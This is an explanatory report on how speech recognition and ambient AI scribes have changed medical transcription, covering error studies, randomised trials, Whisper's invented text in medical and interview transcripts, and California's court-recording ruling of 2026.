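Before speech recognition, a transcriptionist played the doctor's recording through a headset, paused it with a foot pedal and typed the words into a standard format. The work required medical knowledge because some terms sound identical, such as "ilium", a bone in the hip, and "ileum", part of the intestine. Only the context shows which one the doctor meant. The transcriptionist asked the doctor about any prescription that seemed wrong, then returned the report for the doctor to correct or sign. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described this routine in 2001.

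In draft editing, software writes the first version. The transcriptionist then corrects it against the recording, leaves a marked blank for anything inaudible, and returns the draft to the doctor.

Other hospitals leave out the transcriptionist. The doctor dictates straight into the electronic record and corrects the text before saving the note.

| Workflow | Who writes the first version | Who checks it against the dictation | Who signs |
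|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Transcriptionist | Transcriptionist, from the recording | Doctor |
| Draft editing | Software | Transcriptionist, from the recording | Doctor |
| Dictating into the record | Software | Doctor, usually from memory | Doctor |

The doctor signs the note in all three cases and so takes responsibility for any mistake left in it. Unless a transcriptionist is involved, no second person compares the text with the recording before the doctor signs.

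### Errors before and after editing

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) counted the errors at each stage of draft editing. The study used 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado, all with the same commercial software. To make a reference transcript, a pharmacy or medical student replayed each recording at different speeds and looked up unclear passages in the patient's record. Two annotators marked the errors in each version of the notes.

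Two practising doctors then judged which errors were clinically significant. An error counted if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, either directly or through something like a billing mistake.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Share of errors that were clinically significant | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
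| Machine's draft | 7.4 | 5.7% | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 8.9% | 32 of 217 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 6.4% | 17 of 217 |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The number of significant errors fell from 468 to 41, but they made up a larger share of the errors that remained. The machine's mistakes included "verapamil", a heart drug, in place of "Rapamune", a drug that suppresses the immune system. It also gave a 17-year-old patient's age as 70, and wrote that there was "no" obstruction of a bile duct when the doctor had reported one.

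Doctors had much less to correct, but they still cut clinically significant errors from 41 to 21. A few errors got past everyone. One doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

In the same year, Microsoft claimed human parity on Switchboard, where its system and its hired transcribers both got about 6 words in 100 wrong. The medical drafts, with 7.4 errors per 100 words, were not much worse, yet nearly two-thirds of them contained an error that could have affected a patient's care. To replace the transcriptionists without losing accuracy, software would have had to reach 0.4 errors per 100 words on dictation.

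That 0.4 is probably a little too low. The students who wrote the reference transcripts could consult the transcriptionist's version, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. In a sample of 33 notes, each annotator also missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Neither problem is large enough to explain an eighteenfold difference between the raw draft and the edited one.

Besides restoring the doctor's words, the transcriptionists changed the style of 180 notes, for instance by repairing ungrammatical sentences. They also rearranged the contents of 37, usually because the doctor had asked them to.

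### Why hospitals kept editors

Someone who reads only the draft can easily miss a wrong age or drug name, just as they can miss plausible errors in police transcripts. To find such errors, someone has to listen to the recording or remember the dictation.

Transcriptionists listen to the recording as part of the job, while doctors usually check the note from memory, often some time later. In half of the cases Zhou and colleagues studied, the doctor signed the edited note more than 23 hours after receiving it, and in one case the doctor took 146 days.

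Some doctors did not read the notes closely. Sixteen signed notes still contained a blank that the transcriptionist had marked for the doctor to fill in, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A marked blank is easier to spot than a wrong word, so doctors who miss one are likely to miss the other. Another signed note described a lump in the patient's groin as a "grown mass", an error from the machine's draft that both checks had missed.

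Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that handing all the editing to doctors may increase errors. They cite an Australian study from 2017 in which emergency doctors took 18% longer to write notes with speech recognition than with a keyboard and mouse, and made 4.3 times as many errors. In a 2011 study of breast imaging reports, 23% of those produced with speech recognition contained a major error, compared with 4% of those produced by conventional dictation. Software has improved a great deal since, so these studies mainly help explain why hospitals kept editors in the 2010s.

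A transcriptionist's time is also much cheaper than a doctor's. The median transcriptionist earned $19.43 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The average dictation that Zhou and colleagues studied lasted just under six minutes. If editing takes twice as long as the recording, the transcriptionist's work on one note costs about $3.70. If a doctor's time is worth $120 an hour, $3.70 pays for less than two minutes of it, in which the doctor would have to find and correct an average of 38 errors. Playing the recording once would take more than $11 of the doctor's time.

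If better software cuts the errors in a draft from 38 to five, a doctor who has just finished speaking may correct the remaining ones in a minute. Hospitals also may not count the doctor's time as a cost, because a transcription contract appears in the budget but an extra half-hour that a salaried doctor spends on notes in the evening does not. A hospital can therefore lower its recorded costs by moving the editing to doctors, even if their time is more expensive.

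### Software that listens to the visit

With an ambient scribe, the doctor no longer dictates. Speech recognition first transcribes the conversation with the patient, and a language model then turns the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs.

The second step introduces different mistakes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, notes that an ambient scribe interprets the visit as well as transcribing it, so it can omit details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up. If a patient mentions her mother's chest pain, for example, the software could transcribe every word correctly and still list chest pain among the patient's symptoms. The review cautions against applying evidence about older speech recognition directly to these systems.

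Word error rate can score a dictated note against what the doctor said, but it cannot measure the accuracy of a summary of a conversation. A good summary leaves out most of the words, and two careful doctors would summarise the same visit differently. Checking a summary also takes more judgement than checking dictation, because the checker has to decide what belongs in the note.

### What the randomised trials found

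Early studies of ambient scribes mostly compared the same doctors before and after they started using the software. Randomised trials give stronger evidence because they randomly assign who gets the software and when.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months, one group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used Nabla, and a third wrote notes as usual. With Nabla, the time doctors spent writing a note fell by 9.5% relative to the third group. With DAX Copilot, it fell by 1.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

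The benefit was small in absolute terms. Time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds among the doctors without an ambient scribe, according to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*. But doctors with access to either product used it in only about a third of their visits, so the average may understate what regular users gained.

Doctors with an ambient scribe also reported less exhaustion from work. On a scale from 0 to 4, their scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX Copilot and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the comparison group, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX Copilot showed the larger improvement even though it did not clearly save time. Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one, even if it takes as long. They knew which group they were in, so their hopes for the software could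 have influenced their answers.

The UCLA trial provides only limited evidence about errors. Doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and they reported one mild adverse event. Those ratings reflect the errors that doctors noticed. Measuring an error rate like the one in Zhou and colleagues' study would require comparing the notes with recordings of the visits.

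A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger saving. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners were randomly assigned to start using a product called Abridge in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison. With a few extreme values excluded, the software cut the time spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but that result was no longer statistically significant without the extreme values.

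The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The participants were volunteers who wanted to use the technology, so other doctors might benefit less.

The Wisconsin researchers also had a language model grade 7,966 notes on a scale of 1 to 5. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.99 for clarity. Clear prose may make a doctor less likely to suspect a mistake. An automated grader can miss mistakes too, so the accuracy score is weaker evidence than a count by doctors.

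At Duke University, 160 clinicians tried two ambient scribes in turn. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) found that one saved about three minutes more a day than the other. Burnout scores fell with both, and after-hours work hardly changed. Everyone in the trial used an ambient scribe, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall in burnout was due to the software.

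A much larger study without randomisation supports a saving of this size. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted ambient scribes. Relative to the change among the others, the adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, doubts that such a modest saving explains the improvement in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

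Studies without a comparison group have produced more striking results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of users with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. Some of that drop could have happened without the software, for example if the clinicians' workload eased that month.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, rates the evidence that ambient scribes save time as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate shows a saving, but the margin of error includes no saving and even a loss of time. Most of the evidence comes from studies of two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot.

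### Whose work the software replaces

An ambient scribe can take over a doctor's typing, a transcriptionist's editing or a human scribe's note-taking. A human scribe attends the visit, in person or remotely, and writes the note while the doctor talks to the patient. A transcriptionist works from a recording the doctor makes afterwards.

The Wisconsin trial shows how its participants had written notes before. They could name more than one method.

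| Method before the trial | Participants, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Templates | 56 |
| Typing by hand | 55 |
| Fluency Direct, software for dictating into the record | 39 |
| Human scribes | 12 |
| Other dictation | 3 |

Most of these clinicians were already typing their own notes or dictating them into the record. At most a few could have been sending recordings to a transcriptionist, so the software mainly replaced work the clinicians did themselves, and there were few transcription jobs for it to displace. The table may understate the use of human scribes, because the trial excluded clinicians who were unwilling to give up their scribes.

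After the trial, the hospital system extended the software to 556 clinicians and cut back on human scribes. The number of clinicians with a virtual scribe, a person who listens remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of the service fell by $4.4 million. Managers also planned to cut $2 million from the budget because of those savings.

This is good evidence that an ambient scribe can displace people who write medical notes. But Afshar and Baumann count clinicians, and one human scribe may work for several of them, so it is unclear how many scribes lost work. Some may have moved to other customers.

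The hospital made these cuts even though human scribes may save doctors more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a human scribe programme at two emergency departments that reduced the time doctors spent on documentation by 36%, compared with 9.5% for Nabla in the UCLA trial, though the settings were very different. The review also covers a direct comparison, a 2025 study by Morey and colleagues in which doctors treating adults spent 4.3 minutes on notes with an ambient scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A human scribe's note evidently left the doctor less to do, but a hospital may still choose software for its lower price.

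Ambient scribes could also affect medical secretaries, who in England have traditionally typed hospital doctors' dictated letters to patients and family doctors. The software can draft patient letters, referrals and discharge letters from the same recording it uses to write the note, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a 2026 evaluation in England. That would take away part of a secretary's work, though many also book appointments and answer patients' calls.

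### Who does the reviewing

Ambient scribes may well threaten transcriptionists more than earlier software did. With earlier software, the doctor still dictated, and a transcriptionist listened to the recording and edited the draft. An ambient scribe sends its draft straight to the doctor, so if a doctor who used to dictate adopts one, the transcriptionist loses the whole task instead of half the typing. Transcriptionist employment has fallen faster since 2022, which fits this explanation, but the Wisconsin figures suggest that many users of ambient scribes had already stopped needing transcriptionists.

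Others expect much of the work to survive in a different form. Sucharitrak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* that AI tends to shift work from writing notes to overseeing them, and may also shift it from doctors to nurses and assistants. The review leaves open whether overseeing notes takes less effort than writing them.

In one test, ambient scribes made documentation less work, at least during the visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 study, primary care providers spent 36.3% of a simulated appointment on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. The appointments did not become significantly shorter, partly because the providers spent time reviewing and editing the scribe's drafts. Ambient notes also tend to be longer, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review,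 so a doctor may type less but have more to read.

This review work does not protect transcription jobs if doctors do it. In the trials, doctors reviewed the drafts alone. Zhou and colleagues' notes suggest that this will let some errors through, since doctors signed notes with obvious blanks even after a transcriptionist had cleaned up the rest of the text.

Some healthcare providers have tried an arrangement closer to draft editing, in which the software writes the note and a human scribe corrects it before the doctor sees it. *Large Language Models in Surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that in a study by Moura and colleagues, this combination reduced doctors' work outside normal hours by 41.7% and raised productivity, measured by the amount of billable work, by 12.1%. The study tested the software and scribes together, so the figures do not show how much the scribes contributed. A hospital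 paying for both would need to know that before deciding whether to keep the scribes.

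## Invented text in Whisper transcripts and the cost of an error

An ambient scribe drafts its note from a machine transcript, so a false sentence in the transcript can end up in a patient's record. By 2024 Nabla, which made one of the two products in the UCLA trial, had built its software on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper occasionally writes whole sentences nobody said, an error researchers call hallucination.

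### How software can write during silence

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They wanted software that would work well outside a single test set. Earlier recognisers that matched a person on one collection of audiobooks made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

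Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into numbers that describe the sound. Its decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and the text it has already written. The decoder is therefore a language model with audio as an extra input. Clear speech leaves little doubt about the next word. During silence or noise, the audio gives little guidance, so the decoder relies on what usually comes next in written text and often writes a fluent sentence.

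Whisper can mark a segment as containing no speech. Radford and colleagues found this signal too unreliable to use alone, so they combined it with a check on the model's confidence in its words. They still listed "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors.

The training transcripts probably made the problem worse. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many transcripts named the person talking. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) explains that poor or machine-made transcripts can teach a model to connect sounds with unrelated text. For example, if enough videos have the caption "thanks for watching" over their closing music, a model may learn to write that phrase whenever music plays.

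The recognisers of 2016 used an acoustic model to match words to sounds, so their mistakes tended to be garbled or similar-sounding words. Some newer designs also follow the audio more closely than Whisper does. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two such recognisers from NVIDIA on about 10,000 recordings, most with added noise, echo or distortion. They flagged 185 transcripts from one and 116 from the other, nearly all because no four consecutive words matched the reference. Most of these were ordinary recognition errors in short sentences. A language model judged only 1 of the 185 and 8 of the 116 to be fluent inventions. When the researchers disabled parts of the recognisers, the output was often garbled or repetitive, but none of the 354 transcripts checked was judged to be a fluent invention.

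### Careless Whisper

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing ordinary interviews. In the recordings, 437 people retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them all through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

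Transcribing the audio twice helped the researchers find invented text, which tended to change from one run to the next. They looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and were longer than the human transcript, then checked them by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about egg wash.

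Confirmed invented text appeared in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of these segments contained it in only one of the two runs, so the rate for a single run was about 1.2% (312 of 26,280 transcripts). The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses anything Whisper invented identically both times.

A rate of 1.2% per sentence adds up over a conversation. If errors occur independently, 100 sentence-length segments, or about 17 minutes of audio, have a 70% chance of containing some invented text. This is a rough estimate, since Whisper may behave differently on an uncut recording.

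The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Their three categories overlap slightly:

| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | What the speaker was describing | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A boy taking an umbrella | "he killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | A woman phoning her father about a cat | "That's my daughter" |
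| False authority, such as a presenter or website | 8% | Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |

"Harmful" here refers to what the words could do in a real record. The study did not trace any consequences.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group, a statistically significant difference. Koenecke and her colleagues suspected that pauses were partly responsible. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that also accounted for age, education and other traits, longer pauses were associated with more invented text, and aphasia itself no longer had a clear effect. The association was modest, with the model putting the odds of an invention about 28% higher in a segment that is 41% non-speech than in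 one that is 15% non-speech.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, compared six commercial services on longer segments, using transcripts made in October 2023. The researchers confirmed invented text in 56 transcripts. All came from Whisper, and 53 involved speakers with aphasia. This time, aphasia raised the risk of invented text even after the researchers accounted for pauses.

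Microsoft's service had the highest word error rate of the six, but the team found no invented text in its transcripts. A customer who compared only error rates would have preferred Whisper to Microsoft's service.

### Hospitals and the erased recordings

OpenAI warned customers not to use Whisper in "high-risk domains". Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that hospitals were using it anyway. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which the company had trained further on medical language. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits.

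The tool also erased the original audio. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, cited "data safety reasons", and deleting recordings limits what a leak can expose. But William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Without the audio, doctors can check the note only against their memory, and no one can later measure how often the notes were wrong.

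Nabla replied that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but said this could change. OpenAI said it continually studied how to reduce hallucinations and used feedback from researchers when it updated its models.

The investigation established that Whisper was widely used in medicine, but not how many notes contained invented text. Some developers gave the reporters much higher figures than the academic study's. One researcher, for example, had found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, but this informal count of whole transcripts is not comparable with a rate per sentence. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the investigation does not independently confirm that study. The reporters did not identify a patient harmed by an invented sentence, though they pointed out that medical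 confidentiality makes the effects on patients hard to discover.

### Newer models and fixes

OpenAI's updates soon reduced the problem. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. A transcription model that OpenAI released in December 2025 hallucinates 89% less than the original Whisper service, according to company figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. OpenAI will shut down the original service in February 2027, but anyone can download Whisper and run it independently. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of one version at about 4.6 million a month.

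Recognisers from other companies invent text too. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to 3,611 short clips from companies' earnings calls and marked any transcribed words that matched nothing in the audio. The transcripts came from four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA recognisers. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of the clips had invented text. A customer should expect far lower rates, because the researchers picked clips on which the systems disagreed.

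*Careless Whisper* had found no inventions in five rival services, but it looked for whole phrases and reported the comparison only for the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed. The HALAS annotators also counted single words, and many of the inventions they found were as minor as "you" or "okay". Even for the systems that made mostly minor inventions, a language model rated more than a quarter of their inventions as severe distortions of the meaning.

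Tests on other audio also found invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that the recent recognisers Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of recordings that contained only noise. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two models that combine speech recognition with a large language model. The models rarely invented text for parliamentary speeches, but did so in up to 20% of cases for CallHome telephone calls.

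One fix is to train the software on recordings without speech, so that it learns to write nothing for them. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained partly on such recordings. It wrote words for 17% of silent clips, compared with 62% for the standard large model. But it had learned to write less in general, and it recovered only 41% of spoken test phrases, compared with 70% for the standard model.

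Zolkepli's own solution adds synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learns both when to write "thank you for watching" and when not to. The share of silent clips on which it invented words fell to 2.4%, which is one clip in a test of only 42, and the share of spoken phrases it recovered rose to 83%. On real recordings without voices, many of which Zolkepli had collected because they made recognisers fail, the new version still wrote words 48% of the time, down from almost 100%. Zolkepli also ran Whisper without some of its usual safeguards, so these rates of invented text are probably higher than most users would see.

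Other researchers adjust Whisper's internal signals while it runs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues used this method to cut the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 87% to 27%, though errors on real speech rose slightly. A simpler method deletes commonly invented phrases from the finished transcript. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) provides a list of phrases to delete, but such a filter can also remove a "thank you" that someone actually said.

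### What an error costs

Ten invented words add only half a percentage point to the word error rate of a 2,000-word transcript, regardless of what the words mean. The rate is undefined for a silent recording, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a transcript needs to know the expected cost of its errors:

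expected cost = sum over all types of error of (frequency × harm)

Suppose a hospital's transcription software makes only two kinds of mistake. It leaves out an "um", or it changes "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty milligrams". Each counts as one word error.

A missing filler costs nothing. A wrong dose costs $1,000 on average, a figure that allows for the many a pharmacist would catch in time. The hospital can choose between three programs:

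| Program | Missing fillers | Wrong doses | Word error rate | Expected cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0.2% | $0 |
| B | 990 | 10 | 0.2% | $10 |
| C | 480 | 20 | 0.1% | $20 |

Programs A and B have the same word error rate, but only B's mistakes could injure a patient. Program C has half the error rate of program B and costs twice as much.

The same arithmetic shows when an editor is worth paying. A transcriptionist's work on a six-minute dictation costs about $3.70, and the transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study removed 91% of clinically significant errors. If an editor removed 91% of program B's wrong doses, the hospital would avoid $9.10 of expected harm per note. If program B made only two wrong doses per 1,000 notes, editing would avoid $1.82 of harm per note, less than the editing costs. The break-even point is about four wrong doses per 1,000 notes.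 Better software can therefore eliminate an editor's job while some dangerous errors remain. But if each error did ten times as much harm, the break-even rate would be a tenth as high.

OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) similarly recommends that customers measure word error rate and also check whether medication names and numbers are exactly right. The newer models accept a list of likely terms, and OpenAI advises checking that these don't appear in the transcript when nobody said them. If a clinic supplied a list of drugs, for example, a drug the doctor never mentioned could end up in a note.

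### Why fluent errors are expensive to find

The harm from an error also depends on whether someone catches it first. A reader who sees "orchestra violence", an example from *Careless Whisper*, can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins" without playing the recording. An invented sentence about a patient's daughter contains no obvious mistake to alert the reader. Someone has to listen to all the audio to rule out such an error. For a 500-word dictation, that takes about six minutes, compared with perhaps two to read the text.

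Software can't yet do this checking reliably. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested found 58.5% of the Whisper transcripts with invented text, and only 54% of the transcripts it flagged contained any. Flagging text by how predictable its words were worked little better than chance, because the invented text was often as fluent as the real speech. The human annotators, who had the audio, agreed closely with one another.

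*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues more optimistically that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions that occur during speech. That is plausible for a web address in the middle of Cinderella, but less so for a sentence that fits the conversation. Reviewers may miss errors even when they can listen to the recording. Most people in Harrington's experiment had the audio and still missed a denial that the software had turned into an acknowledgement.

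### Rare errors and inattentive reviewers

Accurate software may also make its remaining errors harder to catch. A reviewer who skims drafts will soon notice missed errors if most drafts contain a serious mistake. But if only one in a hundred does, skimming saves time and almost always turns out fine, so the reviewer may gradually stop reading closely.

The evidence for this in transcription is indirect. Some doctors in Zhou and colleagues' study missed obvious blanks in notes that transcriptionists had already cleared of most errors. They may have relaxed because the notes were usually right, but they may also have been busy. The researchers did not give them messier notes for comparison.

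The same study also provides some evidence against the idea. The doctors removed about half of the remaining clinically significant errors, so many doctors were evidently still reading carefully. The transcriptionists caught a much larger share in far messier drafts, but they had the recording, so their success does not show that frequent errors kept them alert. A better test would be to plant the same wrong dose in drafts with many other errors and in drafts with few, then compare how often reviewers catch it.

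Even if reviewers become less careful, better software can still leave fewer errors in the finished notes. Suppose serious errors fall from 50 per 1,000 notes to 10. A reviewer who caught 90% of the original 50 missed five, and would now have to miss half of the 10 to leave as many.

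## Court records in California, Ireland and England

A court reporter can ask a witness to repeat an unclear answer during testimony, whereas someone who later checks a machine's draft against a recording can recover only what the microphones picked up. This matters on appeal because the judges were not in the room and rely on the official record, the version of what was said that a court accepts as authoritative.

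### What a court reporter adds to the text

Kristin Anderson, a Texas court reporter and president of the National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), told the ABA Journal that she can have people repeat anything she isn't sure she heard. If a witness mumbles the name of the man who hit him and nobody asks again, listening carefully to the recording later may not recover the name. Software could in principle flag the unclear answer straight away, but the judge or a clerk would still have to stop the witness.

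But Jones and Kalbfeld noted that courts discourage such interruptions in practice. A reporter's presence therefore gives the court a chance to fix the record, without guaranteeing that anyone will.

Reporters also certify each transcript, so appeal judges know that a named person vouches for its text. Lawyers can question that person about a disputed line, and a state that licenses reporters can discipline one who certifies carelessly. A word error rate measures software's average performance over many recordings, not the accuracy of a particular transcript.

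Many appeals fail without an official record. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) explains that an appeal court presumes the trial judge decided correctly, so the person appealing has to prove a mistake from the record. If the record is inadequate, the judgment stands. For example, if a judge in a custody case refuses to hear the mother's main witness, she needs a record of her request and the refusal to challenge that decision on appeal.

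California lets the parties reconstruct a hearing afterwards. They can agree on a statement of the facts, or the person appealing can draft a summary of the testimony for the trial judge to approve. But the process is cumbersome, and if the sides disagree about what a witness said, the judge whose decision is under appeal decides.

### California's missing records

California's legislature first authorised courts to employ shorthand reporters in 1861, and current law still directs reporters to take testimony "down in shorthand". Section 69957 of the Government Code allows courts to electronically record civil cases involving smaller sums, misdemeanours and minor infractions, but only if no reporter is available. In all other cases, it bars courts from using recording equipment to make the official record.

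The restriction covered high-stakes cases, including restraining orders for domestic violence, child custody, housing discrimination and the guardianship of people who cannot manage their own affairs. For a long time it caused little trouble, because courts generally supplied reporters for civil trials. In the decade before 2018, the state cut court budgets sharply, and many courts stopped sending reporters to most civil cases. Anyone who wanted an official record had to hire a private reporter.

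In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that courts with this policy must provide a free court reporter to people who can't afford one. Many courts couldn't comply. Guerrero writes that the guarantee "has proven illusory", and the numbers in her opinion support this.

| Courts | Period | Hearings without a record from the court |
|---|---|---|
| All of California (larger civil, family and probate cases) | Year to March 2024 | Over 1,000,000 |
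| Los Angeles County | 2023 | Over 332,000 |
| Santa Clara County | 2023 | Over 56,000 |
| Santa Clara County | 2024, to November | 59,000 |

The statewide figure comes from the California Access to Justice Commission, which estimated that people in over 70% of these proceedings had no access to an official transcript. Some of the hearings in the table probably had a record because a party paid for a private reporter.

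A person who asked for a free reporter and didn't get one could postpone the hearing or go ahead without a record. The delay could last months, and the court might have no reporter on the new date either. A legal aid lawyer in San Diego said more than half of her organisation's clients in this position went ahead without a record. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a nonprofit that handles appeals for abuse survivors, said it had turned away dozens of people because nobody had recorded their hearings. In some of those cases, the person's account suggested the appeal had merit.

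The statute kept recorders out of these courtrooms, so when the reporters left, in most cases nobody made a record. Software did not take over the work. Someone who counted only the hearings that reporters attend would see a steep fall and might blame automation.

### The ruling of August 2026

Some courts began recording despite the statute. In September 2024, the Los Angeles court authorised its judges to record civil, family and probate hearings if they made six findings, including that the hearing involved a fundamental right and that no reporter was available at a price the person could afford. Santa Clara and Contra Costa counties soon issued similar orders. All or nearly all of the Los Angeles courtrooms already had recording equipment, so the law had been the main obstacle.

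In December 2024 the Family Violence Appellate Project and Bay Area Legal Aid asked the California Supreme Court to require recording where a court has no reporter to offer. The four county courts named as respondents hardly disputed the facts. They wanted permission to record but resisted being required to. At the hearing in June 2026, the two groups called the shortage of reporters a "crisis", according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*.

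The court ruled unanimously for the two groups on 10 August 2026. It relied on an old common-law power to help people who cannot afford to use the courts. California judges had long used this power to waive fees, and in one case even to waive a bond that protected the other side against losses. They did so even when statutes made the payment compulsory, reasoning that only the clearest wording from the legislature could remove the power. Section 69957 has no such wording about people who can't pay for a reporter, so the court read an exception into it.

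Under the ruling, a court must provide a way to get an official record to anyone who asks for one and cannot afford a private reporter. The court must use a reporter if it has one available, and otherwise record the hearing. The number of people who qualify may be large, because many who can pay ordinary court fees can't also pay for a private reporter. The three counties' own orders had been too narrow because they covered only cases about fundamental rights.

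The court also warned the legislature against reversing the decision, according to the legal commentary *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording of court proceedings* (At the Lectern, 2026). The justices wrote that they would have "serious doubts" about whether the state constitution allowed a reversal.

By early November, people in Los Angeles County could request an official audio record in certain cases if the court had no reporter for them and they couldn't afford one (Dangelantonio, 2026, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings*).

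Guerrero writes in the opinion that courts do not technically need a reporter to make an accurate record, because audio recording has been possible, and fairly simple, "for many decades". Federal courts and many other states already use it. The technology therefore existed long before Microsoft's speech recogniser matched professional transcribers in 2016, and a lower word error rate would not have lifted California's ban.

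### Recording and machine transcription

The California ruling requires audio recording and does not mention speech recognition. A person or software must still transcribe the recording if an appeal court wants a written transcript. American courts combine recording and transcription in different ways.

| Method | How the court captures the words | Who writes the text | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
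| Stenography | A reporter takes them down | The reporter | The reporter |
| Recording with human transcription | Microphones, often with someone monitoring | A transcriber or digital reporter | A person the court accepts |
| Recording with a machine draft | Microphones, often with someone monitoring | Software, then a person who corrects it | A person the court accepts |

In Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit, digital reporters monitor the recording and then produce the official transcript, according to Government Technology. Kentucky has long used audiovisual recordings instead of written transcripts, which eliminates some of the typing. Wisconsin began allowing audio recording in 2019, and a later Government Technology article describes a statewide pool of digital reporters there who can work remotely when local courts are short of staff.

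Court News Ohio describes the third method at an Ohio trial court that records every hearing. When someone orders a transcript, court employee Riedel finds the audio file and runs it through speech recognition software, which produces a Word document. Judge Andrew Ballard had looked for such a tool because transcript requests were overwhelming Riedel. The court must still certify the result, and Ballard says, "Nothing is certified straight from AI." This is draft editing, as in medical transcription, and it lets one person produce more transcripts while a person remains responsible for each one.

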